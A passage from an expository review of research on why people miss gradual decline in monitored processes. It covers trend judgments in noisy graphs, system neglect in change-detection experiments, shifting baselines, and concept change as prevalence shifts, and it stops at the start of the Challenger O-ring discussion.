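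With independent noise, the online adults saw an effect in 33% of the graphs that had none. That rose to 49% when 30% of the noise carried over from each point to the next. They called the effect "definite" in 20% of these graphs, up from 9%, so the extra errors were not merely guesses. The area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, fell from 0.75 to 0.67. The graduate students scored about the same (0.77 and 0.69), even though most of them had used this kind of graph in their own work. Before the practice they expected to get 80% right, but got 69%.

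A statistical test that allows for serial dependence gave false alarms on only 10% of the same effect-free graphs, far fewer than people did. But on series of 20 readings, a cautious test may also miss real effects.

Another experiment tested more directly whether people read noisy trends about as well as the data allow. In it, 91 undergraduates judged from 20 daily readings whether a drug, first given after day 10, had raised a patient's cholesterol. The experiment compared their judgments with a simple rule that subtracts the average of the first ten readings from the average of the last ten.

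| Noise | Area under the curve, people | Area under the curve, subtraction rule |
|---|---|---|
| 75% carried over | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 75% carried over with the sign reversed | 0.81 | 0.999 |

In the second row a high reading tends to follow a low one, so the graph zigzags. The highs and lows cancel out in the averages, and subtraction is almost perfect. People didn't use the information on the screen, and did slightly worse on these graphs than on graphs with independent noise, where they scored 0.84. Zigzags this strong are probably rare in monitored processes. With the more common kind of dependence, people came much closer to the rule, though the rule did better in every condition.

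### What the first graphs teach people to expect

The cholesterol experiment also tested whether early experience changes how people read later graphs. Each student judged three fictitious drugs. For each drug, they first saw 18 graphs and learned the right answer after every one. Cholesterol had risen in 16, 9 or 2 of these graphs, depending on the drug. They then judged 108 more graphs of the same drug without feedback, and cholesterol had risen in half of them.

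The early graphs barely affected sensitivity, with areas under the curve between 0.78 and 0.81, but they shifted the criterion a lot. On a scale where zero is neutral and positive numbers mean a readiness to report an increase, students scored 0.84 when most of the early graphs showed real increases and −0.28 when hardly any did. The difference did not shrink over the 108 graphs. A second experiment with 81 students had similar results.

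This would have been sensible if the drug had kept behaving as it did at the start. The students' mistake was to keep their early expectation after it had stopped being true, and without feedback they had little chance to notice. An overseer whose first months with a process are uneventful may similarly demand more proof of a decline long after declines have become likely. This is an inference, since the experiments took less than two hours and nobody has followed overseers in this way.

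### Forecasters who expect trends to flatten

Someone who has correctly seen a trend may still misjudge where it is heading. Forecasters tend to predict values below the continuation of a rising trend and above that of a falling one, which researchers call *trend damping*. In *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, Lawrence and Makridakis (1989) asked 350 MBA students to forecast from 18 series and compared the results with simple regression. The students' forecasts handled randomness much as regression did but responded differently to the trends. The ranges they gave around their forecasts varied too little with the randomness in the data. So people can allow for noise when judging a trend's direction and still be too sure of their forecasts.

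Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, compared three explanations for why people's forecasts understate trends. People might start from the last reading and adjust too little for the trend. They might pull each forecast towards the average trend of the graphs they have just seen, which in most experiments included both rising and falling series. Or they might have learned from everyday experience that trends flatten out.

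In the first experiment, 662 people saw graphs of 50 past sales figures and predicted the next eight. They damped steep curves, but their forecasts were too steep for curves that were already levelling off. Adjusting too little cannot explain that second error. In a second experiment, 243 people damped steep straight-line trends and exaggerated shallow ones. In both experiments, the other graphs in a session influenced forecasts, so in a third, 965 people each forecast from a single graph. They still damped straight and accelerating trends, and they still overshot the flattening one, though less clearly. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people already have an idea of how steep trends usually are.

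They also argue that this idea is reasonable. In nature and business, growth often speeds up at first and then slows as it runs out of room or resources. In a comparison of statistical methods on 1,001 real series, damping the trend improved forecasts further ahead, and a later comparison on 3,003 series gave the same result. Noisier series needed more damping, and people do damp more when a graph is noisier. Experimenters had counted damping as an error because their artificial trends carried on unchanged. An older study found that Israelis damped their forecasts of rising food prices much less than Canadians did, which fits Israel's greater experience of inflation.

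The reply is convincing for series in general but weaker for a process that is getting worse. Populations stop growing when food runs short, and sales stop growing when a product runs out of buyers, but there may be no similar limit to stop an error rate from rising past 4%. Someone monitoring the process may notice the rise but wait because they expect it to level off. In the third experiment, people predicted slightly higher values when the graph was labeled "profit" than when it was labeled "losses", either out of optimism or because they expected managers to act.

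Damping may be the wrong concern for drift in particular. With the heavier noise, the shallowest line in the second experiment rose by 0.06 standard deviations of the noise per reading, close to the 0.08 of the 500-case system. People continued that line too steeply, which suggests that they do not ignore a slow trend when they can see 50 readings of it. Seeing steeper lines in the same session probably caused some of that overshoot, though, and no one in the third experiment saw a shallow straight line.

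### A graph on display and a question already asked

People need a suitable graph to read trends as well as the data allow. In *Bars, lines and points*, Reimers and Harvey (2022) had over 4,000 people forecast from identical series in different formats. Forecasts from bars were lower than those from lines or points, and less accurate than those from points. Reimers and Harvey also cite earlier work in which people grossly underestimated trends in tables of numbers and did better with graphs. A poor scale can also hide a trend. On a chart ten centimetres tall that runs from 0 to 100%, the 500-case system's rise from 2% to 4% takes up two millimetres. The t value is the same as on a well-scaled chart, but the rise is too small to judge by eye. When readings arrive one at a time, there may be no graph at all.

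The experiments also told people what question to answer. The scatterplot participants knew that every graph either rose or fell, and the flood trainees knew that half of the rivers were rising. They had nothing else to do, they could see the whole record, and their answers affected only a score or a small payment. The voice experiments showed how much it helps to know what to look for, but in an ordinary office someone has to think of asking whether the error rate has been creeping up, probably in a week when the latest figure looks much like the one before.

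## The view that people misjudge how likely change is

Someone who asks whether the error rate is creeping up still has to decide how much a bad week means. That depends on how much the rate varies when nothing has changed and how often processes of this kind go wrong, neither of which can be read from the latest figure. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, introduced the term *system neglect* for the tendency to give these two facts too little weight.

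The idea comes from a finding by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky about situations that do not change. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, and people must judge which from a series of tosses. Only the surplus of heads over tails matters. With four heads in five tosses, the surplus is 3 and the odds that the coin favours heads are about 13 to 1. With 32 heads in 60 tosses, the surplus is 4 and the odds are about 30 to 1. Yet the five tosses seem more convincing, because people respond to how lopsided the result is and underrate the amount of data.

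### Two urns and one possible switch

Massey and Wu's experiments use coloured balls so that the right answer is known exactly. A computer draws balls from a red urn, which holds mostly red balls. Before each draw it may switch to a blue urn, which holds mostly blue balls, and it never switches back. Participants see only the balls, and after each one they estimate how likely it is that the computer has switched. Like a bad week, a blue ball is more common after a change but can occur without one.

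Throughout, participants could see the two numbers that describe each system. The first, q, is the chance of a switch before each draw, which was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. The second, d, is the precision of the signals, or how many times more likely a blue ball is after the switch than before it. Its values were 1.5, 3 and 9. For example, d is 1.5 when the red urn holds 60 red and 40 blue balls and the blue urn holds the reverse.

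The correct way to combine these numbers with the balls is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the switch has happened divided by the probability that it hasn't. After a blue ball,

new odds = d × (old odds + q) / (1 − q)

and after a red ball the formula is the same except that it divides by d instead of multiplying. The fraction allows for a switch just before the latest draw. If p is the old probability, the probability of a switch by now is p + q(1 − p), the probability of no switch is (1 − p)(1 − q), and the ratio of the two is the fraction in the formula.

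When q is 5%, the odds of a change are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, before the first ball is seen. If that ball is blue and d is 1.5, the odds rise to 0.079, a probability of about 7%. If d is 9, they rise to 0.47, or about 32%. Even then, it is about twice as likely that nothing has changed, although a blue ball is nine times as likely after a change as before it.

| Chance of a switch per draw | Precision d | After one blue ball | After two blue balls |
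|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 7% | 17% |
| 5% | 9 | 32% | 83% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 27% | 52% |
| 20% | 9 | 69% | 96% |

*Learning to Detect Change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) uses two blue balls to illustrate complete neglect of the system. A person who looked only at the balls might say 60% in all four systems, which would be a large over-reaction in the first row and a large under-reaction in the last. (The paper prints 92% for the last row, which is the correct figure for a 10% chance of a switch.) People who neglect the system should therefore over-react most where it is stable and the signals are noisy, and under-react most where it is unstable and the signals are precise.

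### What people did with the urns

In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago each judged 18 sequences of ten balls. They earned more for accurate probabilities, and after each sequence they learned whether and when the switch had happened. Massey and Wu compared how far each person's probability moved after a blue ball with how far it should have moved from that person's previous answer, so that an early mistake did not count again later.

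People under-reacted in 11 of the 12 systems. This is compatible with system neglect, which predicts only where people will react more or less relative to the right answer, not whether they will over-react or under-react overall. In the most unstable system with the most precise signals, the typical correct move was 23 percentage points and people moved 12. In the most stable system with the noisiest signals, the correct move was 6 points and people moved 2. The shortfall was larger in the unstable system, as system neglect predicts, but smaller as a share of the correct move, so this comparison alone is weak evidence.

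The stronger evidence comes from a model that estimates which values of q and d would best account for people's answers. Massey and Wu report a weight for each stated value. Multiplying q by its weight, and raising d to the power of its weight, gives these figures:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of a switch | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance people seemed to use | 3.4% | 5.8% | 7.1% | 10% |
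| Stated precision | 1.5 | 3 | 9 | |
| Precision people seemed to use | 2.1 | 2.8 | 5.6 | |

People's answers moved in the right direction as the numbers changed, but not far enough. When the chance of a switch varied tenfold, people answered as if it had varied only threefold.

Random errors could produce a similar pattern, because nearly any error makes an answer too low when the right answer is close to 100% and too high when it is close to zero. In the second experiment, Massey and Wu therefore chose sequences for which the right answer was about 40%, 50% or 60% in every system. For example, the probability of a change is 41% after three red balls followed by three blue ones in a stable, noisy system, and also after four red and two blue balls, in a certain order, in an unstable, precise system. People still tended to give higher probabilities in the stable, noisy systems, where the balls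 suggested a change more strongly. Of 32 students, 29 showed the predicted pattern in most comparisons.

In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball instead of stating a probability, earning nine cents per correct answer. This is closer to the task of a monitor who must either raise an alarm or not. The students changed their predictions after 16.1% of the balls, compared with 11.3% for an ideal player, so on the whole they over-reacted. Massey and Wu suggest that people who state a probability adjust their last answer too little, whereas a choice between two colours doesn't allow small adjustments.

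In the third experiment, students watching the most stable and noisy system first predicted blue when the probability that the computer had switched was, on average, only 11%. In the most unstable and precise system, the average was 90%. Some of this gap comes from the measure itself. In the unstable system, a single blue ball raises the probability to 75% or more, so even an ideal player would first predict blue at 75% or above. In the stable system, a sequence that began with blue balls would need seven in a row before blue was the better bet, so anyone who predicted blue on a hunch would do so at a low probability. The direction of the difference still fits system neglect, but the two averages exaggerate the size of the effect.

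Wang, Wu and Wu, in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, repeated the task with 30 people in a brain scanner and found the same pattern. In an assessment published with the paper, the editors note that other mechanisms could produce it. One is that people pull each stated number towards the average of those they have seen in the experiment, which would make extreme systems seem more ordinary. In the 2013 experiment by Li and colleagues, each participant saw only one system, so they had no others to average it with. The pattern was somewhat weaker but still there, so averaging within the session explains at most part of it.

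### Forecasting demand

A monitored process usually produces numbers, and its underlying level may keep moving instead of switching once. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, tested system neglect in this setting by having people forecast demand for a product one period at a time. Demand in each period was an underlying level plus temporary noise. In some series the level also moved up or down at random each period, and these movements carried over into later periods.

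A good forecaster corrects each forecast by a fraction α of the latest error, meaning the gap between actual and forecast demand. Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, give the formula for the best fraction:

α = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W)), with W = c²/n²

Here n is the size of the temporary noise and c the size of the lasting movements. If c is zero, every error is noise and the forecaster should eventually ignore it, so α is 0. If the two are equal, α is 0.62. If the lasting movements are four times as large as the noise, W is 16 and α is 0.94, so the forecaster should move nearly all the way to the latest figure.

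Katok and Hyndman repeated the two most informative conditions online with 135 students in Texas, and a second team did the same with 139 in Michigan. The original experiment had 43 people in each condition.

| Series | Best α | Original | Texas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The level never moves | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| The level moves by four times the noise | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

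Students in all three samples reacted too much to errors in the stable series and too little to errors in the unstable one. Students in the replications came somewhat closer to the ideal, but their bias was well beyond chance in each replication.

Kremer and colleagues also found that this bias harms forecasts more in stable series than in unstable ones. In a rough calculation with the original weights, reacting to noise with a weight of 0.39 in the stable series makes the typical forecast error about 11% larger than it needs to be. In the unstable series, using a weight of 0.70 instead of 0.94 adds only about 3%, because most of the error comes from movements that nobody could have predicted. The calculation leaves out the other terms in the fitted equation. One of them reflects how students in the stable series also pulled each forecast part of the way back towards a level of about 500,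 which would reduce the extra error a little.

In the unstable series, students in the original study carried the latest rise or fall in demand forward into their next forecast, with a weight of 0.31. Neither replication found this effect for the latest change, though both found a smaller one for the change before it (0.14 in Texas and 0.09 in Michigan). So it's unclear how readily people project short trends in this task.

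### How much people learn from experience

In Massey and Wu's experiments the system changed with every sequence, so people had little chance to get used to any one system. People who monitor a process usually watch the same one for a long time. Li and colleagues therefore gave each of 240 participants a single system for 20 sequences of ten balls, and after each sequence showed them which urn every ball had come from.

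People improved slightly. Their estimates differed from the correct probability by an average of 16.1 percentage points in the first four sequences and 14.1 in the last four. Of the 240 participants, 142 improved, compared with about 120 expected by chance. Nearly all of the improvement came in systems with precise or moderately precise signals.

| Chance of a switch per draw | Average error, noisy signals (d = 1.5): first four, last four | Average error, precise signals (d = 9): first four, last four |
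|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.0, 8.6 | 9.5, 6.0 |
| 5% | 16.3, 17.5 | 14.0, 10.5 |
| 10% | 23.0, 23.1 | 15.1, 9.6 |
| 20% | 23.0, 22.4 | 12.8, 10.5 |

Li and colleagues think the main reason is that noisy systems give contradictory feedback. They counted how often a red ball immediately followed a new blue one, which suggests to the participant that the blue ball may have meant nothing. This happened 74% to 83% of the time in the noisy systems and 41% to 48% in the precise ones. Across the 12 systems, these rates accounted for 40% of the variation in learning. But 12 systems is a small sample, and the study did not vary the feedback separately from the noise, so something else about noisy systems could be responsible.

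Practice is probably even less useful in a real monitoring job. The participants knew q and d exactly and learned the truth after every tenth ball. A claims manager has to estimate from experience how often error rates rise permanently, and may have seen it happen once or never. If nobody investigates, the manager never finds out which bad weeks were due to chance. Li and colleagues suggest that organisations keep better records and make people wait before reacting to a sign of change.

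### False alarms in a process that is fine

The 500-case system can illustrate system neglect in an ordinary office. Suppose a manager treats any week with 14 or more errors as a bad week. At the old error rate of 2%, about 13% of weeks would be bad, or seven a year. If the rate suddenly doubled to 4%, 94% of weeks would be bad. A bad week is therefore about seven times as likely after the doubling as before it, which makes it a fairly precise signal compared with those from the urns.

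If the chance of such a doubling in any given week is 1%, a first bad week raises the probability that one has happened to only about 7%. A manager who responds as though the chance were 20% will put that probability at 64% and start an investigation. In a stable office, that manager will investigate about seven times a year and find nothing each time. Waiting for two bad weeks in a row would cut this to about one false alarm a year, but would usually delay the response to a real doubling by a week.

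This prediction sets system neglect apart from the other two views. If slow change escaped attention, the manager would raise no alarm. If people read noisy data about as well as the data allow, they would raise about as many false alarms as the evidence justified. System neglect predicts too many alarms in stable, noisy processes, where noise also hides drift longest, and misses mainly in processes that fail often and give clear readings.

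System neglect might also indirectly cause misses in the stable processes. After several investigations that find nothing, the manager may start to demand more proof (a stricter criterion, in signal detection terms) and so miss the early signs when the error rate does begin to climb. This is an inference, since none of these experiments followed anyone through months of false alarms or measured their criterion afterwards.

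The indirect evidence is mixed. The cholesterol experiment suggests that an uneventful start can make people stricter, but Li and colleagues' participants who watched noisy systems did not learn to discount blue balls. Their weight on d in the model was 1.01 in the first four sequences and 1.03 in the last four, where 1 is correct, although most of the fresh blue balls they saw had not signaled a change. However, a false alarm cost them at most a few cents, while a manager who raises one may lose a day's work and some credibility.

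People also differ in how quickly they see change. In *Prediction and Change Detection*, Steyvers and Brown had nine observers, themselves included, predict the next position of a highlighted button on a grid 1,500 times. All nine saw the same sequence, and the pattern behind it changed abruptly about once in ten trials. Some observers mistook random variation for change and shifted their predictions too much, while others kept to old predictions too long. Both groups made larger errors than those in between. Two people monitoring the same process could therefore make opposite mistakes, which would not show up in an average over many people.

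A simple rule described most of these observers about as well as a full statistical model did. The rule predicts the next reading from the average of the last few, and registers a change only if the new reading is far enough from that prediction. It works reasonably well for sudden changes, the only kind these observers saw. The urns switch once and permanently, and the demand series drift both up and down, so none of these tasks contains a steady decline.

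The same rule would hardly ever detect anything except noise in drifting data, because its prediction drifts along with the data. In the 500-case system, an observer who compared each week's error rate with the average of the previous ten weeks would find it higher by about 0.28 percentage points on average, or between one and two errors. This average gap would be no larger in week 40, when the error rate had doubled, than in week 11.

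## The view that the idea of normal moves with the data

Some researchers think that people's sense of what is normal drifts with the data, as the ten-week average does, even when nobody calculates an average. A baseline that follows recent experience, so that a worsened state comes to count as normal, is called a *shifting baseline*.

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly made the idea well known in his 1995 article *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that fisheries scientists take the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as the natural state and measure later losses from there. Their successors start with smaller stocks and take those as natural. No generation sees the whole decline, so the profession may aim to restore a stock to a level that was already badly depleted. Most modern stock assessments guard against this by including historical catches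 or by estimating how depleted a stock was when good records began.

Pauly's scientists never saw the earlier stocks, so they had nothing to forget. Papworth and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, call this generational amnesia and distinguish it from personal amnesia, in which people lose track of a change they lived through and believe that things were always as they are now. Both could happen in the office with 500 cases a week. A clerk who joins in week 30 of the drift sees an error rate of 3.5% and has no reason to find it unusual. A colleague who has been there since week 1 would show personal amnesia if they forgot that the rate used to be 2%.

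### Why the gap stops growing

A simple model shows how a moving baseline can hide a decline of any size. Suppose that after each new reading x, a person's baseline B moves a fraction α of the way towards it, as the demand forecasters' predictions did:

new B = old B + α (x − old B)

Let g be the gap between a new reading and the baseline the person brings to it. Once the person has taken the reading in, the baseline has closed part of the gap, and (1 − α)g is left. The process then drifts by s before the next reading, which widens the gap again:

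next g = (1 − α)g + s

While the gap is small, the drift adds more than the adjustment removes, so the gap grows. But the adjustment removes a fixed share, so it removes more as the gap gets wider. Growth stops when the amount removed, αg, equals the amount added, s. From then on the gap stays at

g = s / α

In the 500-case system, s is 0.05 percentage points a week. With α at 0.2, the gap settles at 0.25 points, which is 0.4 times one week's noise, and stays there however far the error rate climbs. The table compares this gradual rise with a sudden jump from 2% to 4%, with noise left out.

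| Week | Drift: points above the original 2% | Drift: points above the moving baseline | Sudden jump to 4%: points above the moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The jump stands out in its first week, but half of the gap closes by week 4, and by week 10 the new level looks only slightly worse than normal. So a moving baseline hides drift and also limits how long people have to react to a sudden change before they get used to it.

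Some evidence of the drift remains even when the baseline moves. With ordinary noise, 60% to 65% of weeks would be above the moving baseline, compared with half in a stable office. A manager could notice that most weeks were "a bit worse than usual", but would miss this clue by judging each week separately, because no single week looks alarming.

For any baseline that averages past readings, the gap equals the drift per period times the average age of those readings. The average age is five weeks when α is 0.2. It is 5.5 weeks for the ten-week average, which gives the gap of 0.28 points.

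Pauly's scientists fit the same rule. Each keeps a fixed baseline from the start of their career, but new scientists keep replacing those who retire. If careers last 30 years and retirements are evenly spread, the average scientist's baseline is 15 years old. A fish stock that loses 1% of its original size every year will then look about 15 percentage points below normal to the average scientist, whether it has fallen to 60% of its original size or to 30%.

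Nobody has measured α for people's sense of what is normal. The nearest figures are the students' weights of 0.29 to 0.39 in the stable demand series. With those weights, the gap would settle at only 0.13 to 0.17 points. But the students were predicting the next figure, not judging what was acceptable. A manager can expect 4% next week and still think the office should be at 2%. The moving baseline leads people to tolerate a decline only if what they expect also becomes what they find acceptable, and that has to be tested separately.

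### Fishers, farmers and bird counters

Most of the evidence on shifting baselines comes from asking people of different ages how their surroundings have changed. Papworth and colleagues say such studies must show that the environment has changed and that people's perceptions agree with the biological records. Without those checks, a researcher cannot tell whether young people are unaware of the past or old people are exaggerating it. When they asked residents of a Yorkshire village about bird numbers, Papworth and colleagues found signs of both generational and personal amnesia, but a single village can't show how common either one is.

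Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, collected 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of what people perceived. About 80% of the measures came from people who work directly with natural resources, such as fishers and farmers. Among the 64 measures with a clear direction, older or more experienced people held the higher baseline in 55 and younger people in 9.

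The size of the difference between generations varied widely. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who thought their water had become worse and scarcer was over 70% lower among younger generations than among older generations. In an Italian study, the youngest fishers considered over 80% fewer seabed species depleted than the oldest did. Other studies found almost no difference.

The count of 55 out of 64 is less reliable than it looks. Soga and Gaston recorded only the direction of each result, so a small, weak study counts as much as a large, careful one. The average study scored 2 out of 5 for quality. Researchers may also have not published studies that found no age difference. Soga and Gaston suspect this particularly in fisheries research, where age differences were often the main topic.

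Another problem is that older people may remember the past as richer than it was. Soga and Gaston doubt that this had a strong effect, because nearly all the studies took place where the environment was deteriorating. But most of the studies lacked the historical records to check people's memories.

Even if the count is right, it supports only one of the two kinds of amnesia, in which newcomers start from a worse state. The age difference counts against the other kind, in which people who were there all along quickly forget, because older people can hold higher baselines than younger ones only if they still remember some of the earlier state. If everyone's baseline closely followed the last few years, a fisher of 70 and a fisher of 25 in the same harbour would describe the same normal catch. None of the 73 studies followed the same people over time, which would test this directly.

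People whose work is to monitor nature may be less prone to shifting baseline syndrome than the public. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, found evidence of it in large online questionnaires about ten British bird species. But Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021), in *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, found no significant effect of experience when they interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who monitor, manage or set targets for birds in England. Newer and longer-serving people gave similar answers about the current, maximum and target numbers of all six species.

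The sample of 44 people was small, but the researchers calculated that any effect a larger sample might reveal would be too small to matter much in practice. Any effect may be small because people who work with birds can consult counts from before their time, but this is a guess, since the study did not compare people with and without such records.

### What people remark on when the weather changes

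Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, estimated how fast people's idea of normal weather changes. They used every Twitter post sent from a known location in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, a total of 2.18 billion posts by 12.8 million users. They identified posts about weather with a list of weather words and checked the method by hand on 6,000 posts. They measured how remarkable people found the weather by the number of weather posts in each county each week.

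The study compared each week's temperature with the 1981–1990 average for the same county and week of the year. Since then, some counties had warmed a lot at certain times of year, while others had hardly changed or had cooled. The same unusual temperature was therefore new in some places and familiar in others, so the study could test whether familiarity reduced the number of posts. The analysis controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, and lasting differences between counties, seasons and years.

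People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and time of year. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C colder than in the 1980s prompted extra posts, but not in counties that had already had such cold for more than five years in a row. Weather from two to eight years earlier cancelled out the effect of the current temperature, and the weather two to four years earlier mattered most. Interest in unusual heat in humid places seemed to fade even faster, although there was less data and the estimates were less precise.

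A baseline like this is probably a little under five years old on average. By the rule for the gap, a region that warms by half a degree per decade would never seem more than about a quarter of a degree warmer than normal, which ordinary year-to-year variation easily hides. Moore and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation with 40 simulations of the 21st-century climate under very high emissions. Measured against the moving baseline, 26% of years on average were cooler than expected, even though the country grew much hotter.

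People might stop mentioning unusual weather because it no longer bothers them, perhaps because they have bought heaters or air conditioners. Moore and colleagues tested this by using two standard methods to score how positive or negative posts without weather words were. These posts were more negative in the weeks with the most remarkable cold or humid heat. The effect persisted after five to ten years of the same conditions, long after the extra weather posts had stopped. Moore and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, but unlike the frog in the story, these people seem to have kept minding the conditions.

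The study has several weaknesses as evidence about individuals. It compares places and does not follow people, so some users may have moved to a county recently and never known its earlier weather. The tone of posts is a crude measure of mood, and finding no evidence that the effect faded does not prove that it lasted. News stories may also influence what people post about, though media organisations sent fewer than 5% of the posts in a sample the researchers inspected. The findings concern average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think people may be slower to get used to storms, floods and fires.

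It's also unclear how much we can infer from a lack of posts. In a first, simple analysis, belief in climate change was related to how unusual a county's temperatures were compared with the moving baseline, even after the researchers controlled for total warming since the 1980s. That suggests the baseline affects people's opinions as well as what they post. But nobody asked the users whether winters had changed since their childhood, and many who had stopped posting about the cold might have answered correctly.

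### Feeling less, forgetting and no longer mentioning it

When people stop reacting to a worse state, at least three different things could have happened. *Habituation* is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening, as when someone who lives near a busy road stops being bothered by the traffic. Forgetting is the loss of the earlier state from memory. People can also simply stop remarking on something because it is no longer news, while they still remember how things were and still dislike how they are now. In the claims office, a manager faced with a 4% error rate would differ in these ways:

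| | Remembers the old 2% | Minds the 4% | Brings it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Yes | Less and less | Rarely |
| Forgetting | No | Perhaps, but not as a decline | Not as a decline |
| No longer remarking on it | Yes | Yes | No |

The weather study counts against habituation, because people's mood still suffered. It can't separate the other two, because the posts don't show what people remembered. The age studies suggest that many people who have lived through a decline can still describe the earlier state when asked. Together, these findings suggest that silence about a decline is poor evidence that people have forgotten it, at least over a few years. However, the two kinds of study differ in subject and participants, and no one has measured memory, feeling and remarks in the same people as conditions got worse.

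The remedy depends on which of the three has happened. A chart of the early readings helps people who have forgotten the old rate. It does little for people who remember it but no longer care, and who may need a reminder of the errors' consequences. For people who have only stopped mentioning the problem, regularly asking whether the process is worse than it was a year ago may be enough. When everyone in a group has stopped mentioning it, the group may be close to what Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance.

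### Standards that move with the cases

An error rate often depends on someone's judgment of which cases count as errors. If that person's standard shifts as the cases change, the rate will be wrong, and charting it will not help people notice the change.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed that a standard can move. In their first study, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and said whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other group, after the first 200 dots, this share fell in stages from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, the second group widened its idea of blue and began calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue. Levari and colleagues call this *prevalence-induced concept change*.

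The researchers then tried to remove the effect. Each study also had a comparison group that saw a constant share of blue dots.

| What the researchers changed | Students in the study | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Told students that blue dots would become less common | 39 | The concept still widened |
| Asked students to judge the same dot the same way each time | 91 | The concept widened at least as much as without the request |
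| Also promised $10 to the five most consistent students | Same 91 | The concept widened about 30% less |
| Made blue dots rare all at once | 37 | The concept widened as much as when they became rare gradually |
| Made blue dots more common, from 6% to 50% | 22 | The concept narrowed |

The same thing happened with more complex judgments. When threatening faces became rare, students began to call neutral faces threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports a similar widening in what people count as mental illness, though the effects were small.

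Most of these experiments made problems rarer, but someone who monitors a decline sees problems become more common. Only the last row of the table covers that case. As blue dots became more common, students came to call dots "not blue" that they had called blue when blue dots were rare. A reviewer whose standard shifted in the same way would start to let borderline faults pass as faults became more common.

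Suppose a reviewer checks the office's letters, and over 40 weeks the clear errors rise from 10 to 20 a week and the borderline ones from 20 to 40. If the reviewer always counted half of the borderline letters as errors, the weekly total would rise from 20 to 40. If the reviewer counts only a quarter of them by the end, the total rises to just 30, and half of the decline is missing from the record. With the same noise, a regression would then need about 1.6 times as many weeks to detect the trend.

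This example goes well beyond the evidence. The study in which blue dots became more common had 22 students, and the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, a far bigger change than an error rate rising from 2% to 4%. Levari and colleagues also did not test the effect of an increase with faces or research proposals. They point out that d′ can't be calculated for these tasks, because nothing determines exactly where purple ends and blue begins.

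Feedback also makes a large difference. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, note that in most research on rare targets, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans, people become less willing to report a target as targets become rarer, and miss more of them. This usually happens when people learn after each answer whether they were right, or already know that targets are rare. A "yes" is then wrong more often, so they say it less. The widening that Levari and colleagues found occurs without feedback, and Lyu and colleagues consider it the weaker and less consistent of the two effects.

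In one experiment, 25 people without medical training looked at pictures of white blood cells and judged whether each was a blast cell, an abnormal cell that is often a sign of leukaemia. Each person did one block with feedback and one without. In each block, half of the first 120 cells were blast cells, and a fifth of the next 240 were. The twelve people who had feedback first became much stricter about calling a cell a blast cell as blast cells became rare.

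These twelve stayed strict about calling a cell a blast cell when they began the block without feedback, even though half of the cells were blast cells again. Their criterion c averaged 0.89 while blast cells were common, close to the +1 of the observer who wants strong proof in the first section's table. It was 0.83 over the first 60 cells of that stretch and 0.91 over the last 60, so they showed no sign of adjusting. Their sensitivity was about the same throughout. Students in the cholesterol experiment similarly kept the expectations they had formed from the first graphs.

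Both experiments in which targets became more common without feedback suggest that people would miss more borderline faults as a process got worse. The students judging dots narrowed their idea of a target, and the novices judging blood cells kept a strict standard after the reason for it was gone. The blood-cell experiment used twelve novices and 120 pictures, so it is weak evidence of what an overseer would do after a quiet first year.

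Instructions did not keep people's standards fixed in the dot experiments, which suggests that reviewers should not rely on memory to keep theirs fixed. A colleague can help by slipping a few letters from the first month into each later month's pile. If letters that counted as errors in March pass in November, the standard has moved, and the office's error figures understate the decline.

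## The view that organisations see decline and accept it

On this view, people in organisations often notice bad readings, record them and discuss them in formal meetings, but then move the limit so that the readings fall inside it. An individual reviewer's standard, by contrast, can slip without the reviewer knowing. Most of the evidence comes from inquiries into the loss of two NASA space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in her study of the Challenger loss.

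### The seals on Challenger's boosters

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint between segments of one of its two solid rocket boosters. Each joint was sealed by two rubber O-rings, a primary ring and a secondary one as backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings at all, so the original standard was no damage.

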